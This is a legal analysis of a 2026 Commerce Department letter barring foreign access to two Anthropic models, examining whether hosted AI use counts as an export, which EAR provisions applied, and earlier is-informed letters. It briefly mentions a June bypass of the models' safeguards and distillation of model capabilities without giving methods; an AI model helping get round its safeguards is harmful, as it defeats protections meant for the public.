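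BIS kept both a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips produced with US technology. The control list still covers advanced chips and some related software and technology, but it has no entry for models or their weights. Unless another entry applies, weights now fall under EAR99, so a US developer can normally export them without a licence. BIS can still try to restrict a particular developer by letter, but there is no longer a public threshold that lets developers work out in advance whether their weights are on the list.

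### Can an answer be technology?

Rozenshtein's theory that a model's answer may itself be technology has some intuitive appeal. A consultant in Virginia who emailed a foreign client instructions for building a controlled hacking tool would be exporting technology, and it is hard to see why the same instructions should not be controlled just because a model wrote them.

Under this theory, a lawyer can also tell what the technology is for by reading the model's answer and seeing what it helps to build. An existing entry on the control list, ECCN 4E001.c, might apply. It covers technology for the development of "intrusion software", which broadly means programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run an attacker's instructions. A note to the entry exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. So an explanation of how to design an attack that antivirus software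 will miss could need a licence, while a report of a flaw to the company responsible for fixing it would not. Amazon's researchers mostly got Fable 5 to identify flaws, and much of that work might be exempt if its purpose was to fix them.

The Harvard Law Review accepts that the theory avoids one difficulty, since a user plainly receives the answer. But the June letter did not rely on the theory. A ban on a whole model also blocks answers that nobody has requested yet, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

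Commerce could write a new letter about outputs, but the point about future answers is harder to overcome because it limits the theory to answers that a model actually gives. Rozenshtein himself saw that Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards could not hold back the controlled answers. The dispute would then be about how serious the June bypass was rather than about definitions.

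Mayer Brown suggests reading the directive more narrowly, as an attempt by BIS to deal with the models' offensive outputs rather than a claim of jurisdiction over AI models in general. That reading doesn't match the letter's terms, which required Anthropic to get a licence to help a foreign customer with anything at all.

### Does publication take a model outside the rules?

The EAR generally do not apply to published technology or software. Under section 734.7, they count as published once the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further, for example from a library, an open website or a subscription that anyone can buy. Open weights fit this description well, and BIS confirmed in a note to entry 4E091 that the entry did not cover published weights. A developer that lets people download its weights but forbids them to share copies has a weaker claim that the weights are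 published.

Because of this exclusion, the 2025 rule let a company post its most advanced weights online for the whole world. The company still needed a licence to send the same weights to a single bank in India, and BIS would probably have refused. BIS's data-centre guidelines, which AGORA reproduces, also say that nothing in them should prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

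BIS based its decision not to control open-weight models on the facts of January 2025. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Open weights also allowed small companies to build products such as translation tools, and independent researchers to study safety. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching. An open-weight model with the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 would make that judgement much harder to defend, and copies could spread widely before officials revised it.

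Section 734.7's exclusion for published software is a weaker defence for hosted models. Harvard Law Review calls it a "plausible out" for Anthropic because it covers widely disseminated software, and Fable 5 was open to hundreds of millions of people. But those people received only the model's answers, so they had no copy of its weights or code to pass on. Mythos 5 was available only by invitation, so there is no real case that it was published.

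Anthropic could, however, use Commerce's theory against it. Commerce has a release to license only if using Fable 5 reveals the model's technology to the user. But in that case, Anthropic had already revealed that technology to anyone who signed up, which looks a lot like publication. Commerce could reasonably reply that Anthropic never offered Fable 5 without restriction, since it blocks users in China and filters what everyone else can ask for. Commerce would still have to show that using a hosted model reveals technology.

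### A temporary place on the list

BIS can list a new item faster through the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items that no other entry covers but that could give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that BIS wants to control for foreign-policy reasons. The Y stands for the product group's letter, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. A listing lasts for a year unless BIS extends it, which gives the government time to seek agreement with other countries on a permanent control.

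BIS used the category for a machine-learning product in January 2020, when it listed certain software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS defined the software by its functions. The listing covered only programs that let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses in an image, adjusted those samples for scale, colour and rotation, trained a neural network on them, and then used the network to find similar objects.

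Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 for AI models once it has identified the technical parameters of concern, so that every developer would know the thresholds. This would replace two product names with a published test. The test would be harder to write than the one for imagery software in 2020, because that software had a single function, whereas a general-purpose model's ability to attack software is closely tied to its ability to write and repair it. BIS would have to fall back on a measure of training, as it did in 4E091, or find a reliable way to score dangerous abilities. Even a well-written entry would establish only that the model is a controlled item. Commerce would still need to show that a customer in Paris who sends the model a question receives an export.

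## Is using a hosted model from abroad an export?

When a customer in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's servers receive it and send back an answer, but the model's weights and code stay on the servers. Commerce's June letter treated this exchange as an export of the model, a position Mayer Brown calls novel. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Lutnick expanded laws on transferring sensitive technology to target the "mere usage" of AI models.

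The location of the servers matters. To run Fable 5 in an Irish data centre, Anthropic would have to send the weights to Ireland, which would be an export just like sending any other file there. The question is harder when the model stays on servers in the United States and people elsewhere use it.

### Sending an item or releasing technology

Commerce had to satisfy the definition of "export" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016). Apart from a provision on spacecraft, the definition covers two kinds of act. The first is sending an item out of the United States, whatever the recipient's nationality. The second, called a deemed export, is releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

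Sending software abroad is an export whatever form the software takes, but a deemed export of software must involve source code, the readable version that programmers write, not the object code that a computer runs. BIS treats source code as technology for this purpose because reading it shows how a program works, while running the program shows only what it does. A company can let a foreign colleague in Ohio use a controlled program on an office computer without a deemed-export licence, but it may need a licence to email the same program to Germany.

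Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when someone exchanges it with a foreign person in speech or writing. Anyone who causes a release needs the same permission they would need to export the technology or software to that foreign person.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains what "reveals" means. Seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, because a visitor who glances at a machine may learn nothing about how to build it. "Theoretical or potential access" is not a release either, because it reveals nothing until the person uses it. An engineer with the password to a folder of blueprints has not received them until the folder is open. Some commenters asked BIS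 to say in the rule that an inspection must "actually" reveal technology, but BIS declined because it thought the text was already clear.

In the same document, BIS confirmed that the EAR do not control services as such, except when Americans knowingly help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons in certain countries. Otherwise, a company that provides a service needs a licence only if it also exports a controlled item, for example by emailing a client a controlled design.

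### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS applied these rules to cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering questions from particular companies.

A company that rented out computing power asked whether it was exporting anything when foreign customers used its machines. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) said it was not, because it shipped no commodity, software or technology to the user. The company did not have to ask customers' nationality. But the EAR would cover any controlled software it sent them, and any unpublished manuals or advice on using the service. BIS also warned that the provider would still need a licence if it knew its service would directly assist prohibited weapons work. So even under the opinion most helpful to Anthropic, a provider can need a licence because of what a customer is doing.

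In 2011, BIS considered whether a cloud company makes a deemed export when its foreign network administrators might see controlled technology that customers have stored. It concluded that the company does not, because it is not the "exporter" of its customers' data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) criticised this reasoning, since the deemed-export rule exists to cover people who give a foreigner access without exporting anything in the ordinary sense. The opinion would be little help to Anthropic, whose foreign engineers work with the company's own technology.

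The closest precedent for a hosted model is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). The provider supplied both the software and the computers, and customers used all of an application's features on a US server without downloading it. BIS described a foreign user who sends data to the server and gets processed data back, much as a chatbot user does. It concluded that there was no export of software. Foreign government users therefore needed no licence to use certain restricted encryption programs on a US server, even though sending them the same programs could require one.

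After this opinion, DeButts (2014) wrote that companies now had complete guidance on serving foreign customers from the cloud without an export licence. Mayer Brown reports that industry has relied widely on all three opinions. The Bureau of Industry and Security still had them on its *Advisory Opinions* page in August 2026, two months after the June directive.

The opinions don't settle the matter, however. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The company in that case could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model, screens the requests and generates the answers. BIS also said in 2014 that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining what technology it meant. That qualification is Commerce's best starting point for defending the June directive without abandoning its own opinions.

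The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "export" more broadly for certain encryption software. Under *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, making a program available for transfer abroad counts as an export, unless the provider takes precautions against unauthorised transfers. A company can therefore export such a program by posting it on a website, before anyone abroad has downloaded it. BIS has no similar rule for AI models, and even the encryption rule concerns people obtaining a copy of the software.

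### Does an answer reveal the model?

Commerce's best argument is that a user who never sees the weights can still obtain much of their value. A rival can give its own model some of the same abilities by training it on enough of the hosted model's answers, a process called distillation, although the two models' weights will differ. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that this risk makes access equivalent to a release, and notes that Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities this way.

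This argument has some support in the rules. A release can occur through a written exchange, and a chatbot conversation is plainly one. BIS also took distillation seriously in its 2025 rule on model weights, which included a special count for models trained on another model's output. It would be odd for the law to control the weights file strictly but not a practical way of reproducing much of what is in it.

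Harvard Law Review replies that object code raises the same problem. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, although doing so is difficult and inefficient. BIS nevertheless leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule, so on this view the chance of distillation shouldn't make access to a model count as a release either. The comparison arguably understates Anthropic's case, because someone with object code has the whole program to study, while a Fable 5 user has only the model's answers.

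The comparison is less useful for users abroad, since sending object code out of the country is an export. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also clarified that a release of software includes object code under a separate rule on "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys. Under that rule, someone who hands over a key knowing that it will release controlled software needs the same permission as for transferring the software. Access information lets someone read encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form. An API key, the code that identifies a customer's program to Anthropic, only lets the customer send questions and doesn't give access to the weights, though Commerce might compare it with a password of this kind.

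Distillation also takes a great many answers, so it gives Commerce a much stronger case against some users than others. A laboratory that sends millions of carefully chosen questions may extract something that counts as technology, while a person who asks for help with a cover letter does not. The possibility that this person might start distilling the model is the kind of potential access that BIS said was not a release. The argument therefore supports limits on bulk querying, or action against known distillers, better than it supports requiring a licence for every foreign customer. The 2025 BIS rule that dealt with training on another model's output did not restrict API access.

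Commerce would also have to identify what technology the answers contain. BIS states in a note to its rules on scope that information that does not meet the definition of technology is generally outside the EAR. A chatbot's recipe for soup, for example, isn't information needed to build or run the model. Rozenshtein's theory about dangerous outputs avoids this problem when an answer helps someone make a controlled item, but in that case the export is the answer's contents, not the model.

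### Four users under the June directive

Commerce's case is much stronger for some users than for others. The 12 June letter purported to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to users as different as a Canadian developer in Toronto who uses the API, a foreign engineer in San Francisco who handles the weights, a foreign student in Ohio who uses the chatbot, and a US citizen in Paris.

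The letter covered the developer in Toronto both as a foreign person and as someone at a foreign destination. According to HEAL Security, it also covered sending the model out of the United States "in any manner". But Anthropic sends the developer only answers, and the 2014 opinion strongly suggests that this is not an export of software. If the developer asks for a program, the answer may be software that crosses the border. Most such programs would need no licence for Canada, though, whereas the letter required a licence for the model regardless of what it wrote. The legal basis was weak, and Commerce would have to rely on distillation or on the term "technology", which the 2014 opinion does not define.

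Commerce had a much stronger case with the engineer in San Francisco, assuming that the engineer is not a permanent resident or protected person. The letter required a licence for the deemed export to the engineer's country. Someone who opens or copies the weights gets far more than an answer from the model, and probably receives technology. If the engineer had permission to open the files but never did, that would not be a deemed export. Anthropic could also argue that weights resemble object code, because a person can't read them and only a computer can use them. Commerce would reasonably answer that weights are information needed to use the model, not a program in themselves, but no court has considered that argument.

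This part of the order was relatively well-founded, yet it was among the first that Commerce gave up. Axios reported that Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 on 26 June, after determining that appropriate safeguards were in place.

The letter again required a deemed-export licence for the student in Ohio, but this part of the order had very little support. The student never receives the weights. If the servers are in the United States, nothing leaves the country, so Commerce must show that the chatbot released technology or source code. The chatbot may well give the student source code for a homework assignment, but not the model's own source code. The exclusion for object code also allows running a program. Harvard Law Review concludes that if using the chatbot is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals' access within the United States.

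The order also applied to the US citizen in Paris. Anthropic and much of the press described it as a ban on foreign nationals, but the letter, as News Times quoted it, also covered every foreign destination. That is normal in export law. BIS does not count a transfer between two Americans as an export if both are in the United States, or both in the same foreign country, but a file sent from California to Paris crosses a border. If Anthropic sent this person the weights, it would be exporting them. With hosted access, however, the weights don't move, and Commerce can't argue instead that the access is a release, because the definition of release requires a foreign person. The legal basis was therefore even weaker than for the Canadian in Toronto.

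### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the June directive, the House of Representatives voted to give Commerce power over remote use. Representative Lawler brought up the bill on 12 January under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It passed by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*).

The bill would amend ECRA so that Commerce could control remote access to an item as well as its export. A Congressional Research Service summary, carried by Congress Docket, defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. Commerce could add other forms of access by regulation. According to Baker McKenzie, the government could control remote access only if it determined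 that use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

That definition would cover the developer in Toronto. It would apparently also cover the student in Ohio if the servers were elsewhere, because it doesn't require the user to be abroad. It would not cover the US citizen in Paris, who is not a foreign person. Commerce would no longer have to argue that an answer releases the model, but it would still have to show that the model is an item under US jurisdiction.

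Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought Commerce needed more authority to control remote access. Rozenshtein writes that the House thought the bill was necessary because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of hosted US software. Much of the bill would be pointless if existing law already covered hosted access.

This evidence is useful but not conclusive. Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency arguably has already, and courts tend to be cautious about inferring much from a bill that only one chamber has passed. Baker McKenzie also quotes the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which welcomed the bill as a way to stop adversaries from using technologies such as AI chips through the cloud, so the 369 members who voted for it were not necessarily expressing a view about chatbots. The bill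 is stronger evidence alongside the three advisory opinions, because they show that Commerce had taken the same narrow view of its powers.

The bill is not law. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* listed it as pending before the Senate Banking Committee in late June 2026. That committee also has a companion bill, which Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

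### Controlling the chips instead

In November 2026, Commerce found another way to restrict remote computing, with a new rule, § 744.24, that controls the chips in a data centre according to who will use them. Chips are physical goods on the control list, and shipping one abroad is clearly an export. BIS can therefore attach a condition about remote customers to the sale of the chip without having to claim that those customers receive an export whenever they log in.

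According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies if the seller knows, when it supplies the chips, that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from China or another covered country. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable.

Computing power becomes significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them:

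12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the centre will rent 1,000 of them to a company based in Shenzhen. It would still need one if those 1,000 chips were split between two sites that were linked and worked as a single system. The centre could not avoid the rule by serving Japanese banks first and switching to the Shenzhen company later, because the control also applies to a change of use after the chips have arrived.

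Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, and the firm expects the threshold and how linked sites are added up to be key issues.

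According to Wiley's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule materially narrows the freedom BIS had given cloud providers but does not entirely overturn its earlier position. The 2009 opinion had let a data centre rent out chips to customers who could not have bought them without a licence. The new rule limits such rentals, but BIS did not declare that remote use is itself an export, or that someone who uses hosted software receives the software.

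BIS described the problem as companies getting around its restrictions through data centres in third countries, and the rule is poorly suited to a model hosted in the United States. It would not require a licence for any of the four people above. It also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips or uses a model in a Virginia data centre, because a chip that has never left the United States has not been exported.

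## Did the powers cited in the letter cover a worldwide ban on two models?

Even if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items under the EAR, and answering a foreign customer's question exports them, Lutnick still needed a legal power to require a licence for every country and every foreign person. He cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which deals with the risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, which deals with emerging technologies.

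### The military-intelligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its controls on military intelligence in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. The current text of section 744.22, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, requires a licence if an exporter knows that an item is meant for military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia or Venezuela, or in a country in either of two further groups. The agencies BIS names include some in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

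Under paragraph (b), BIS can inform a company that it needs a licence for "specific" exports because there is an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," military intelligence in those countries, even if the company knows of no such risk.

Some of this wording helps Commerce. The rule applies to "any item subject to the EAR", so it did not matter that no enforced entry on the control list covered the models. It also applies to the listed countries' military-intelligence services "wherever located", so an officer of the GRU, Russia's military-intelligence agency, is a forbidden customer in Vienna as well as in Moscow.

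The definitions are narrower. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. Civilian spy agencies fall under a different section, 744.21. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items, or building something into them, in support of such an organisation. A GRU officer's use of Fable 5 to break into a power company might not meet the end-use definition unless the attack involved one of those items. Commerce would do better to rely on the officer's employment by the GRU, a military intelligence agency, than on the attack.

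The licensing procedure is also poorly suited to a general ban. An applicant must supply all known information about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. That makes sense when BIS suspects a particular buyer. If Anthropic had applied to serve an accountant in Toronto, it would have had no military-intelligence user to describe, and BIS would still have presumed that it should refuse.

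### If Anthropic could not sort its users

Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it found that using this worry to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, was "without precedent".

Commerce could reasonably answer that the risk of "diversion" to China required it to restrict exports to Canada, and that paragraph (b) allows this. Goods are diverted when they go to one customer and end up with another. Online accounts are especially easy to divert, because anyone with the password can use them from almost anywhere. Anthropic already blocked its products in China, but a Chinese intelligence officer would probably hide their identity when signing up. Anthropic also said that it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short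 notice. On those facts, a licence requirement for the listed countries alone would have stopped mainly the people who were honest about where they were.

The argument is fairly strong for members of the public whom Anthropic could not identify, but much weaker for people it knew. Anthropic had hired the foreign engineers and chosen the organisations that used Mythos 5. Lutnick restricted all of them on 12 June, two weeks before the partial exemptions that Axios reported. Officials had doubts about at least one organisation on Anthropic's list, which gave them some reason not to trust the whole list immediately, but those doubts don't explain why a Canadian engineer at Anthropic needed a licence.

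Lutnick could have required a licence for any foreign user whose identity Anthropic had not verified. Fable 5 would probably still have gone offline for a while, but Anthropic's staff could have kept working on the flaw, and the company would have had a way to bring customers back.

The argument also has no obvious limit. Many online services can't reliably sort their users by nationality, and many have some military use. If those two facts were enough to justify a ban, BIS could use section 744.22 to close a satellite-map website to every foreigner.

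Congress gave some guidance on this in ECRA's statement of policy, which appears in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021). Congress said national-security controls should be "tailored" to core technologies and other items that could pose a serious threat. It acknowledged that one country's controls are generally less effective when the item is widely available abroad. It also said the system should be transparent and predictable, but flexible enough to deal with new threats. A judge could use that last passage to support either side. However, Congress let officials use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement, which makes it harder for Commerce to rely on flexibility alone.

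### Can an interim control come first?

Section 4817 does not depend on military intelligence or a list of countries, so it looks like a better basis for a worldwide requirement. An export-control expert said in a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used this power before.

The difficulty is the procedure. FindLaw reproduces the section, under which the President must run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider:

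- how far other countries have developed the technology,
- what export controls might do to its development in the United States, and
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

The process must also include a notice and comment period so the public can respond to the government's proposals. Soon after ECRA passed, the law firm Akin Gump wrote that the act effectively required BIS to lead a "regular order" process for adding such technologies to the EAR (*The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, 2018).

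The power that Lutnick cited comes next in the statute. The Commerce Secretary must set controls on "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the subsection that contains the interagency process. The Secretary may do this by publishing regulations or by imposing interim controls. The statute's example of an interim control is telling someone that an export needs a licence.

"Interim" most naturally refers to the time between identifying a technology and publishing a regulation about it. On that reading, a letter can't replace the agencies' decision that a technology is essential to national security. Commerce can restrict the technology by letter only after that decision, while it drafts a rule.

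Commerce can reply that if it had to ask for public comments before sending a letter, interim controls would be nearly useless in an emergency, because companies would have months to export the technology first. Congress mentioned letters specifically, so it must have wanted them to be useful. It also required the process to include a comment period, but didn't say the period must end before any interim control begins. Several agencies could therefore meet on a Friday morning, identify a model as an emerging technology, restrict it that afternoon and ask for comments later.

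Even that generous reading requires some kind of interagency decision. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that the action against Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review. He said that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global. That may be correct for letters under section 744.22, but it is a problem under section 4817, which requires an interagency process to identify the technology. Officials from several agencies had discussed the models, but Commerce would have to show that those discussions, or some earlier exercise, amounted to the process that Congress described.

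Four House members, two from each party, raised this problem on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office released. They asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

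The members cited section 4817(b)(2) for the process, but the process is in subsection (a)(2). Subsection (b)(2) covers how strict a control should be. It requires the Secretary to consider which countries already face export restrictions and the technology's potential end uses and end users. The minimum is a licence requirement for exports to countries under a US embargo. Congress set no maximum, so Commerce may impose a worldwide requirement under this power. It must first consider differences between countries and users, however, and Lutnick's letter treated Britain and Russia alike.

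The Secretary also may not use section 4817 to control technology described in section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" from certain economic sanctions. Commentary on the June directive has tended to miss this limit. Harvard Law Review wrote that the EAR lack this protection, which is right in general, but Congress included the same protection in the emerging-technology power that Lutnick invoked. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, Commerce would have to rely on section 744.22 instead.

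### What earlier letters covered

BIS's is-informed letters have become more common and much broader since 2022. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) wrote that BIS rarely used them. By April 2025, *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China*, from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, described their increasing use.

On 26 August 2022, the government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence for future exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022) quotes the securities filing in which the company disclosed this. Lowenstein Sandler connected the Nvidia letter to section 744.21, which covers military end uses and is worded much like section 744.22. Nvidia's competitor AMD received a similar notice. Six weeks later, BIS published a rule that created new control-list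 entries for advanced chips, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) explains. This is how an interim measure should work, because BIS acted quickly against the most important companies and then specified the controls so that everyone else could follow them.

In April 2025, BIS sent letters restricting exports of the H20 chip, which Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market, and its equivalents. The restriction covered China, other countries under US arms embargoes, and companies with headquarters or parent companies there. According to Miller & Chevalier, the stated reason was the risk that the chips would be diverted to Chinese supercomputers. But by August, BIS had approved the H20 for sale in China, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research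 Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

In May 2025, BIS sent three makers of chip-design software letters setting requirements for sales to China. It withdrew those requirements in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), called the letters novel because they named China as a whole instead of particular buyers. But BIS's 2022 letter to Nvidia had already covered all of China.

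One odd precedent is ethane, a component of natural gas that chemical plants use to make plastics. Fortune (2025) reported that BIS required licences to ship it to China because of an "unacceptable risk" of military end use. One exporter, Energy Transfer, said that its licence requirement applied whenever a party to the sale was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere, according to Industrial Info Resources. About half of US ethane exports go to China, and the Chinese military is very unlikely to have been the main customer. BIS dropped the requirements in early July 2025, roughly a month after imposing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Rules for Ethane Exports to China, Producers Say* (2025).

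Much of what looked shocking in June 2026 therefore had precedent. BIS had already used private letters to restrict general-purpose products and exports to whole countries, and it had withdrawn restrictions after negotiations. The lack of a detailed explanation also had some precedent, since the reason BIS gave the ethane exporters would have been hard to defend in public.

The worldwide scope was new. Each earlier letter depended on a connection with China or another named country, so an ethane exporter could still ship to India without a licence and Nvidia could still sell H100s in France. Anthropic, by contrast, could not offer either model to a foreign person anywhere.

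BIS had also usually written to several competitors at about the same time, as it did with Nvidia and AMD. A letter binds only the company that receives it, and in June 2026 Commerce sent one to Anthropic alone. Rozenshtein noted reports that Commerce had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Officials said that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. If that was their reason, competitors could have learned from a published description of that level when they would need a licence too.

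The effect was also harsher than for ordinary software. Chinese companies that had already installed the chip-design programs could keep using them in 2025, although they lost updates and support. Fable 5's customers had nothing installed, so they lost all access in one evening.

### An item control without the procedure

An end-use control is supposed to distinguish between uses or users. BIS's country-wide letters had already weakened this distinction, though they still depended on the destination country. Exporting ethane to a Chinese plastics factory required a license because someone else in China might use the gas for military purposes.

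In June 2026, Lutnick turned an end-use power into an item control. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign user access to the two models, whether that user was a GRU officer who wanted to attack a power grid or a Canadian schoolteacher who wanted to mark homework. The same users could use Anthropic's other models without a licence.

Commerce can impose item controls, but Congress attached a procedure to them, which Lutnick avoided by sending a letter. The Secretary must keep the list of controlled items in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Another section of the U.S. Code requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and explain why. Lutnick also avoided a published BIS entry, which every company could have seen. To write one for Fable 5, Commerce would have had to describe what made the model dangerous, and any competitor's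 model that fitted the description would also have needed a licence.

Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for new releases. This supports Hoefer's (2026) warning in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that individual enforcement decisions can come to work like a rule before anyone sets out to write one. After the June directive, a developer with a powerful new model had good reason to fear a similar letter, but there was no published test for whether it would get one.

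The government's reply is that Congress approved of letters. Another provision of ECRA requires the Secretary to maintain processes for informing people, "individually by specific notice", that they need a licence. It lists no countries or end uses. The next paragraph allows any other action necessary to carry out the act, unless another law prohibits it. On this view, the listing procedure is for permanent and general controls, while letters are for urgent cases in which consultation would take too long.

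That argument is reasonable, but Lutnick did not make it. Mayer Brown identifies only sections 744.22(b) and 4817(b)(1) as the letter's legal grounds, and US courts normally judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time. The paragraph on individual notice can also be read as covering only how BIS tells a company about a licence requirement, in which case the requirement itself needs another legal basis. Otherwise, the Secretary could restrict any item by letter, and the limits in sections 744.22 and 4817 would have very little effect.

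### How lawyers read it

The lawyers most sympathetic to the order did not discuss the two provisions in detail. Rozenshtein found the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, when Commerce's legal basis was not yet public. Loveless, an export lawyer, called the government's case "persuasive" in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. In Loveless's view, a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability that export law exists to govern, and the cautious course is to stop the export first and argue about the technical facts later. This is a good defence of acting quickly, but it does not explain why a rule about military intelligence in certain countries should apply worldwide.

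Those who worked from the letter were more critical. In *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, Phillips-Robins (2026) called the letter "legally deeply flawed", mainly because he thought there was no export to restrict. Harvard Law Review called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued, argued that the directive exceeded the authority ECRA grants, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

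A court that reached these questions could uphold the letter if it treated the risk of diversion as a national-security prediction that officials are better placed than judges to make. It would also have to accept that "specific exports" can mean all exports of a specific product. It could give weight to Anthropic's statement that it could not sort its users, and to the requirement having lasted less than three weeks.

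A more sceptical court would ask why BIS listed countries in section 744.22 if a risk in one of them could justify restrictions on all the others. It would also ask when the agencies had identified the models as an emerging technology. *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* (Bullock, 2026) described Lutnick's letter as mostly legalese, and the letter would do little to help the government answer either question.

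The court could also uphold only part of the order. Section 744.22 might support a temporary requirement for customers Anthropic could not identify, but not for the company's own engineers or for organisations that Commerce could check. An order limited in this way would have left Fable 5 unavailable to most of the public in June, but let the people who could fix it keep working.

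## Should the law control the tool or punish its misuse?

Even an order limited to customers Anthropic could not identify would have kept a general-purpose tool from many people because a few might misuse it. Some people who work on AI policy object to that in principle. They think the law should target harmful uses and the people responsible for them rather than general-purpose tools. Others reply that a few tools are too dangerous for this approach, and that the strongest AI models may be among them.

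### The case for regulating uses

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) compares an AI model to a hammer. Injuring someone with a hammer is a crime, but lawmakers have no special rules for making hammers. They also didn't regulate the protocols behind web pages and email, and instead held people liable for how they used them. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules on developers.

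People with less at stake had already made this argument. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. A developer who had to guarantee this for a model could not release it and could only offer the public a narrow service built on it. The following spring, Howard added that if the makers of such tools were liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make them (quoted in Willison 2024). Commerce restricted Fable 5 even though Anthropic already offered it only through the kind of service Howard described.

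The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a more qualified version of the case in a spring 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say a government needs a stronger justification the more an intervention acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than those who cause the harm, and bypasses normal procedure. The June directive, which came after the essay, arguably did all three. But they don't reject export controls altogether, and they call those on chips a modest intervention.

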